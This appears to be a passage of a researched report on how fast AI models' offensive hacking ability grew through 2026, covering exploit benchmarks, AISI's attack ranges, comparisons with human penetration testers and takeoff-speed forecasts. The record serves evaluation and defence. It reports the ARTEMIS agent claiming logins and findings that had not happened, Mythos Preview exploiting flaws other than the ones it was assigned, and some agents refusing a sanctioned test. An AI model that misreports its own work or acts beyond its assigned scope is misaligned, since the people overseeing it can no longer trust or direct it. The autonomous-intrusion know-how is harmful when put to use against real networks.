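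| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

In May 2026, standard protections stopped about 70% of the exploits that the best model could build without them, and every exploit from four of the seven models.

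Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, so a score of 157 is better than it looks. All the models together exploited 239, counting some longer runs. Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws after the two-hour limit, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. The newer Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided that a flaw couldn't be exploited and gave up early.

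The stronger models also exploited flaws other than the ones they were given. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one in its instructions, sometimes because it had noticed a more useful one nearby. Wang and colleagues didn't count those 69, though they would have been successes for a real attacker.

In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8 with every protection on, and recorded how far each model got as well as whether it succeeded. The agent had three attempts at each flaw and could see the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw is. Getting past V8's own sandbox was the hardest step for most models.

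| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Lee and Brumley's own scaffold, a test that recorded only full success would have shown no difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, although GPT-5.5 was clearly closer to it. When they used OpenAI's scaffold instead, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code.

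Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, for a total of about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited, including failed attempts. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, which gives a rough idea of what the work is worth when people do it.

Mythos Preview also built an exceptionally reliable exploit for one V8 flaw. It worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee and another specialist, who had written an earlier exploit, had once discussed the plan the model used and quickly dismissed it as too complex. This one example doesn't show that the model is superhuman at exploitation in general.

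### Models that anyone can download

Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, and companies that host their own models can add safeguards. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it ran any commands in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Developers have much less control over open-weight models, because people can download, modify and run them on their own computers, and nobody can recall a model after its release.

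In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench's 41 flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 achieved full code execution on none of them, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 on average. When the institutes counted intermediate steps, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

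The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits. K3 may therefore have been more useful, despite its lower score, to someone who couldn't get past a closed model's safeguards.

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Before doing so, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, because it didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real flaws:

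| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

The test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) uses recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with security protections turned on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code.

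All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If it did, removing the attack material lowered the model's score by only two tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after it has learned from text. Most of the improvement remained when the attack material was removed, so it probably came from practice at coding and other general work. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to build exploits. If the skill mostly comes with being good at programming, developers can't remove much of it by filtering attack material out of the training data.

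K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but fully exploited none of ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws, so Moonshot's test is evidently easier for these models. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test shows that it is far better than K3, but not whether it can get past V8's sandbox.

### How long was the lag?

On websites, AI's ability to exploit flaws hardly lagged behind its ability to find them. In 2024, GPT-4 could exploit most of a small set of flaws when given a description of them. Finding the flaws was harder for it than exploiting them.

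On well-protected software, AI began producing working exploits about a year and a half after it began finding flaws. Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in October 2024, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which wrote exploits for browsers and operating systems, in April 2026. Most of the change came in the last two months. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found hundreds of serious flaws but could exploit almost none of them, while Mythos Preview could do both.

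Other developers caught up quickly. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By July, the leading closed models averaged slightly more full exploits on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview had in May, although the versions on public sale had safeguards.

Models still find many more flaws than they can exploit. Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities by April, but its published exploits number in the dozens or low hundreds, many for flaws that others had already found. Part of this gap will never close, because some flaws, such as the one in FFmpeg, may give even the most skilled attacker too little to work with.

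## Can they carry out a whole attack alone?

A working exploit usually gets an intruder into one machine. Reaching a customer database or a research server can take dozens more steps, and the risk of failure compounds with each one, as it does in an exploit chain. If each step succeeds with probability s, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing n steps is s^n. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 32-step attack in about 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would succeed in about 52%.

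Few attackers give up at the first mistake, though. Suppose an agent notices a fraction d of its failures and repeats those steps for as long as it takes, while any failure it doesn't notice ruins the attempt. Its chance of eventually getting a step right is then

s / (1 − (1 − s)d).

Over 32 steps, noticing failures makes a large difference to the chance of completing the attack:

| Success rate of each try | Notices no failures | Notices half | Notices 90% |
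|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 26% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 98% | 52% | 72% | 94% |

An agent that fails 30% of its tries but notices 90% of those failures completes more attacks than one that fails 5% of its tries and never notices. An agent could therefore become much better at whole attacks just by checking its work, without getting better at the individual steps.

The formula overstates an agent's chances in some ways. It treats failures as bad luck, but an agent that has misunderstood the network will probably make the same mistake again. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as crashing a server the agent needs. Retries also use up tokens, and on a guarded network each one may alert somebody. Real steps aren't equally hard, and a single step that is beyond the agent will stop it, however reliable it is at the rest.

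### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI says its attack chains begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the agent doesn't have to trick an employee or break in from outside.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a March 2026 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of how AI models performed in a simulated attack on a company, probably this one. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse at managing several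 processes at once and at work that their training data rarely covered, such as analysing programs without the source code.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Open-weight models followed within months, as these results from AISI and from its joint tests with CAISI show:

| Model | Reported | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks |
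|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US closed models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. It finished in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in the figures AISI published in May. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

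With only ten attempts each time, chance could easily produce the difference between Mythos Preview's 3 completions and its later 6. Even if the improvement was real, it didn't require a big change in skill. If all the steps were equally hard, 3 completions in 10 would mean the model got past each step about 96% of the time, counting its repairs, and 6 in 10 would mean about 98%.

The count of full attacks leaves out how far Mythos Preview got in the attempts it failed. It averaged 22 steps over its first ten attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. A real intruder who got that far might already have useful passwords and control of several machines. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so it would probably have done better with more.

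Kimi K3's single completion may matter more than you would expect from its low score, because anyone can download the model and run it as often as they like. At a success rate of one in ten, 22 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. This works only if the failed attempts don't alert the victim, and The Last Ones had no defenders to alert. Open-weight models were also improving. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, reached only step 11 on average.

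K3's average in July was close to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the best open-weight model was about five months behind on this range.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and factories. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it was harder than The Last Ones. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could finish it, but the newer version of Mythos did in 3 of 10 attempts.

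The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. To complete three attempts in ten, a model would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time over 32 steps, but only about 84% of the time over seven. Either the steps in Cooling Tower are much harder on average, or one or two of them stop most attempts.

In its early failure, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later completions are more informative because the model had to get through both parts.

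### A route that nobody planted

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower each contain a deliberately planted attack route, so an agent is never looking for something that doesn't exist. AISI ran a preliminary test of the harder case, where there may be no route to find, when it used models to search the copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI reports that finding it cost less than £150, and that its engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

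Zero Energy tests the same ability on a network designed to keep intruders out. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers are divided among three separate systems of accounts and permissions, one for the corporate side, one for managing the network and one for research, so control of one doesn't automatically give control of the others. According to Zorz, the range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for malicious activity, and a workstation reserved for the most powerful accounts.

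Each agent started on a computer that was connected to the network and had standard hacking tools, but the agent had no account on the company's Windows systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research computers and gave it no hints about how to do it.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
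| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed on the older ranges. GPT-6 Astra has 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

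The models guessed at how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check their guesses, and combined what they learned from different machines. When their tools didn't work, they repaired them or built new ones. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models noticed when a step in the long chain failed and found another way to do it, which is better than simply trying again. Over 15 hours of work, that ability probably matters more than getting each command right the first time.

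Short tests are a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. In Irregular's short simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. But on Zero Energy, a long attack with no known route, Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. The short tasks were too easy to show this difference.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range to last much longer. Constantin reports that AISI also thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to review their risk assessments.

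### How hard was Zero Energy?

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate there were 75%, it would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But the result doesn't show what share of other well-protected networks the model could break into, because AISI used the same network in every run.

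The network was also weaker than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore gives much less evidence about whether they could have got through the outer defences.

Real networks are full of such mistakes, and finding them is part of a hacker's job, so in one way the mistake makes the result more realistic. But it also makes the result weaker evidence about a network whose owner has made no such mistake. Specialists worked for five months and still left an opening they hadn't intended, so companies that put in less work probably leave openings too.

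Some other protections were missing for practical reasons. AISI had switched off Windows features that use virtual machines to protect passwords and other secrets, because they worked badly inside a network that was itself made of virtual machines. The computers also lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. Each omission may have made the attack easier, but the published results don't show by how much.

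Other differences from a real company could help either the attacker or the defender. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that make many real companies easier to attack.

These results may not be the models' best, even with the safeguards off. Zorz notes that AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

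Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. That can be true even though the same model solved Zero Energy, the network AISI describes as its hardest. Irregular tests current products with their defences on, while Zero Energy lacked recent updates and some of Windows' own protections, so it seems to have been only moderately hardened. A company network also combines many products, and an intruder can often get in by exploiting how they fit together, without defeating the strongest of them.

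### Nobody was watching

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy is probably a defending team. Software on each machine could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI investigated the alarms, cut the intruder off or changed the passwords. An agent that needs 15 hours and many experiments would give a competent security team a lot of time and evidence.

Defenders would probably have made a difference, at least against earlier models. The NCSC said in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on simulated networks and found that they often triggered honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch intruders. They also left warning signs when defences were active, failed at long chains of steps after the first break-in, and got inconsistent results when the researchers repeated a test. The paper concluded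 that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

That conclusion is probably out of date for reliability, since the Astra models were perfectly consistent on Zero Energy, but it may still hold for stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so whatever let Astra solve Zero Energy barely improved its ability to avoid detection. However, the models had little reason to hide. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, and without one, a model that can hide may not bother.

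A test with active defenders would be more informative than another test on an undefended range. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in 12 of 12 runs when a security team could disconnect any machine that looked suspicious, that would be far better evidence that it could attack a real company alone. If it succeeded in only two, the failures would probably be because it wasn't stealthy enough.

### Against ten professionals

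None of AISI's ranges shows how the models compare with people working on the same network. Even the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. The best direct comparison is still the live test of ARTEMIS at a university in late 2025, in which Lin and colleagues compared it with ten professionals and several other AI agents. Some of the results, in order of total score, were:

| Rank | Tester | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score |
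|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The professional who beat ARTEMIS had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start. ARTEMIS might have finished closer to first place if everyone had started together.

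Most of the other agents couldn't keep going. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their ten hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as the two agents that refused, but never refused itself. It ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten. To work that long, it kept a task list and notes, and regularly summarised its progress and started afresh from the summary.

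ARTEMIS's most typical error was to report a success that hadn't happened. In one case it tried default passwords on a website, received a standard message that the request had worked, and reported that it had logged in. The site had actually rejected the passwords and sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. An unnoticed failure like this can ruin a long attack, because every later step would rely on access that the agent doesn't have. Despite ARTEMIS's checking module, 2 of the 11 reports from the better version were wrong, as were 5 of the 11 from the GPT-5 version.

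ARTEMIS also tended to move on too soon. When they found a flaw, the best professionals often used it to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away and looked for another. On one system, ARTEMIS reported a minor misconfiguration and missed a flaw that would have let it take control of the machine.

ARTEMIS was better than people at following several leads at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, it immediately assigned a sub-agent to it, and at its busiest it had eight running in parallel. One of the top professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

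Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four of the flaws it had missed if it was given hints. The hints, given to the GPT-5 version, ranged from detailed descriptions to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once. They concluded that it had trouble recognising where a flaw might be, and much less trouble exploiting one. Fang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 on known web flaws. Neither test shows how much the results depended on the hints.

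ARTEMIS was also cheaper than the professionals. Over ten hours at its hourly rate, it cost about $30 per valid report with GPT-5 and about $66 with the stronger mix of models. The professionals would cost about $87 per valid report at the average wage of $60 an hour. These figures exclude the time spent rejecting false reports. Including it would narrow the gap, especially for the GPT-5 version.

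The university test gave every tester a student-level account at the start and counted separate flaws, with no final target to reach, so it did not measure a whole attack. It is good evidence about how agents compare with professionals at searching a large network, but little evidence about how they handle long chains of dependent steps. The models are also more than a year old. ARTEMIS came second using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

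### Which standard have they reached?

The best AI agents are now very probably better than a typical professional at attacking an undefended network. ARTEMIS had already outscored nine out of ten professionals with 2025 models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay an average penetration tester for less than three hours. A typical tester would be very unlikely to break into that network in that time, or even in the 15 hours the model took, though nobody seems to have published a human attempt.

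It is much less clear whether they are better than the best individual. The best professional beat ARTEMIS, though with a head start, and no published result compares anyone of that calibre with the Astra models on a whole network. On Zero Energy, those models experimented on unfamiliar services and built their own tools, as very good human researchers do. AISI could test this by giving a few elite testers the same starting point and several weeks.

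There is even less evidence that AI can beat the best teams. The ten professionals at the university together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, while the better version of ARTEMIS had 9 valid reports. A good team therefore finds far more flaws than its best member, and an AI would need to beat the whole team. Many copies of a newer model might do that, but the university test ran only one ARTEMIS at a time. State agencies also spend months inside networks whose owners are looking for them, and no test described here has tried this with an AI. SpecterOps and the NCSC helped to design Zero Energy's defences, but neither was defending it when the models attacked.

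None of these results comes near to testing Bostrom's standard, better than everyone else combined.

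## Has the growth been gradual or sudden?

In April 2024, the best AI agent on record could exploit a handful of known flaws, mostly in web software. By December 2026, two models could break into a purpose-built company network without help. Whether this growth was gradual depends on what people expected and how they measure it.

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected one machine to leap ahead, while Hanson expected many small, shared improvements. Bostrom later described three possible speeds for a "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

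The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a position closer to Hanson's in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also be valuable, so people would use it, and the world would change a good deal before the extremely capable one arrived. By his test, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be extremely fast by historical standards.

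Applied to hacking, Christiano's view implies a series of models, each somewhat more dangerous than the last, with people using each one before the next appears. Yudkowsky's view allows for years of mediocre AI hackers followed by one that nobody can defend against.

### What would count as gradual?

"Gradual" can mean at least three things that the record can test:

- **No jump off the trend.** Each new model is about as good as earlier progress would lead people to expect. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures jumps by how many years of ordinary progress arrive at once, and looks for jumps of ten years or more.
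- **Warning before each threshold.** Before a model can do something dangerous, an earlier model can nearly do it, and somebody notices.
- **Time to respond.** The interval between the warning and the danger is long enough for people to fix software, change rules or delay a release.

Growth can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ability that doubled every two weeks for a year would stay on trend, but nobody would have time to respond. A sudden jump might do little harm if the developer kept the model private while others prepared.

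### How a cyber time horizon works

Success rates on a fixed set of puzzles are a poor measure of long-term growth, because they stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed a measure with no such limit for software tasks, and AISI has adapted it to hacking. It works in four steps:

1. Testers collect hacking tasks of many different lengths and time human experts on them, or ask experts to estimate how long they would take.
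2. They run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve to the model's success rate against the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, such as 80%.

METR's version uses a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 80%, the horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). A model that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if k is 1, and 30 minutes if k is 2.

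AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's, which are self-contained and test skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

### How fast has the horizon grown?

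In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). A horizon that starts at L and doubles every d months reaches L × 2^(m/d) after m months. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth gives

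16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes, or 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted.

Independent researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025) combined five public sets of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 5 months. He used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. Peters then founded Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit group in Australia, which ran a larger study with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

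| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | What 16 minutes becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 37 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 8 months | 45 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 69 minutes |
| Peters | to June 2025 | about 5 months | 84 minutes |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 94 minutes |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates it | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 116 minutes |

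The two Lyptus figures come from the same study, so the choice of starting date alone can change the estimate a lot. A change in starting date may also partly explain AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7. The estimates that start in 2024 are all between 4 and 6 months, which is good agreement for groups that used different tasks.

The horizons are harder to compare than the doubling times. Peters estimated a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, at a 50% success rate. Lyptus estimated roughly three hours, at the same success rate, for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. A trend drawn through those two estimates would double every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. The gap between the estimates probably comes mostly from differences in the tests. For example, Peters gave each model only one attempt at a task.

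### How far can these numbers be trusted?

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on its token budget. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that a larger budget raised one model's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. AISI also finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A fixed budget therefore understates newer models' ability more, and true growth is probably faster than measured growth.

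How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high for the long tasks, the newest models look better than they are.

AISI also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Six tasks are too few to show how well the models do on long tasks in general, since a model that could reliably do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing all six in a sample. Rerunning the models on the same six wouldn't show how they do on other long tasks. AISI therefore can't say how long the newest models' time horizons are.

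The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust. When AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, 16 minutes would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes in a year.

### Why steady growth can look sudden

A test that records only complete success can turn steady improvement into an apparent leap. Suppose an attack has 32 steps of equal difficulty, one failure ends it, and each generation of models fails half as often per step as the last:

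| Chance of failing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

The middle column shows no sudden change. But if testers gave each generation ten attempts, they would probably see no complete attacks from the first two generations, then about two, four and seven from the next three. Anyone who looked only at completions would think that AI had suddenly learned to carry out whole attacks.

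AISI's results on The Last Ones look a lot like this. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. That gain required only about a halving of the failure rate per step, but Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in some of its attempts.

Releases also make progress look more sudden. A developer may improve a model every week, but outsiders see the progress only when they get a new version. Mythos Preview's scores on AISI's tests rose noticeably when AISI received a later version of the same model, even though there had been no new release.

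### Did the pace really change in 2026?

Running the same arithmetic backwards, from steps completed to the failure rate per step, removes the threshold effect. If the simulated attack on which the NCSC measured nearly sixfold progress in 18 months was The Last Ones, the older model completed fewer than three steps. That implies a failure rate of about 27% per step, compared with about 5% for Opus 4.6, so the rate halved roughly every seven months. By July 2026, the leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps, which implies a failure rate of about 0.7%, so the rate halved about every two months between February and July.

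This crude calculation treats every step as equally hard, and each average comes from only a few attempts. But only a large error could turn two months into seven. The pace probably did increase in 2026, but by less than the count of completed attacks suggests.

The time horizons support the same conclusion. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, a doubling every 4.7 months would have given the best models a horizon of about 40 minutes in April 2026. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was four hours, it was about a year ahead of the trend. That is a tenth of the jump that AI Impacts looks for, although a year is a long time in a field where ability doubles two or three times a year.

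OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview almost at once. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because the jump didn't leave one model far ahead of the rest for long.

Some evidence suggests that the change was less abrupt than it looked. Constantin reports that the security company Armadin had dismissed public hacking tests as saturated by late 2025, months before Mythos Preview. Its agents presumably ran in better scaffolds than AISI's deliberately simple one, so some of the ability may have existed before standard tests detected it. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results also shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. One extra model has a limited effect on a fitted line, but that figure shows no sign of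 a comparable jump in general software skill.

AISI hasn't published a doubling time that includes the models of late 2026, so the later evidence comes from other tests. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, with GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
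| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Easy" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges are hard for models. About two months later, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges from the same set as Sol had. Its evasion score barely changed from Sol's, so whether growth looks sudden depends on which hacking skill one measures.

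British officials have described two sets of 2026 models as a leap. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought a "step-change". In December, after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Step changes about eight months apart differ little in practice from a very steep trend. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

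### What forecasters expected

Forecasts from before this period mostly underestimated how fast AI hacking ability would grow. In *The Security Threat of AI-Enabled Cyberattacks* (2022), a report for Finland's transport and communications agency, the security company WithSecure expected well-resourced attackers such as state groups to be the first to develop AI that could direct an attack. It expected the techniques to spread later to less skilled criminals. The strongest known systems instead came from commercial developers building general-purpose models for paying customers.

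In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the models of 2030 would probably be superhuman at some particular tasks, including hacking. If finding more flaws than any individual does counts as superhuman hacking, part of his prediction came true about four years early.

In January 2024, the NCSC assessed how AI would affect hacking over the next two years. It assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and warned that one could significantly affect malware and zero-day exploits. The two years ended in January 2026, and the following month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had found hundreds of zero-days. The assumption was reasonable for the period it covered, but anyone still relying on the assessment that spring would have been badly misled.

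The NCSC issued a new assessment in May 2025, looking ahead to 2027. It expected AI tools to give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems, and said that keeping pace with the best models would almost certainly be critical to security for the next decade. It also judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still be needed. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack by itself in a test. The forecast was about real attacks, so this doesn't strictly refute it, but the technical need for skilled people was disappearing well before 2027.

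*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came closer. It describes a fictional company's models month by month, and was meant as one plausible course of events. The company's leading model in late 2025 is already a good hacker. By early 2027, a successor is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can run at once and find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

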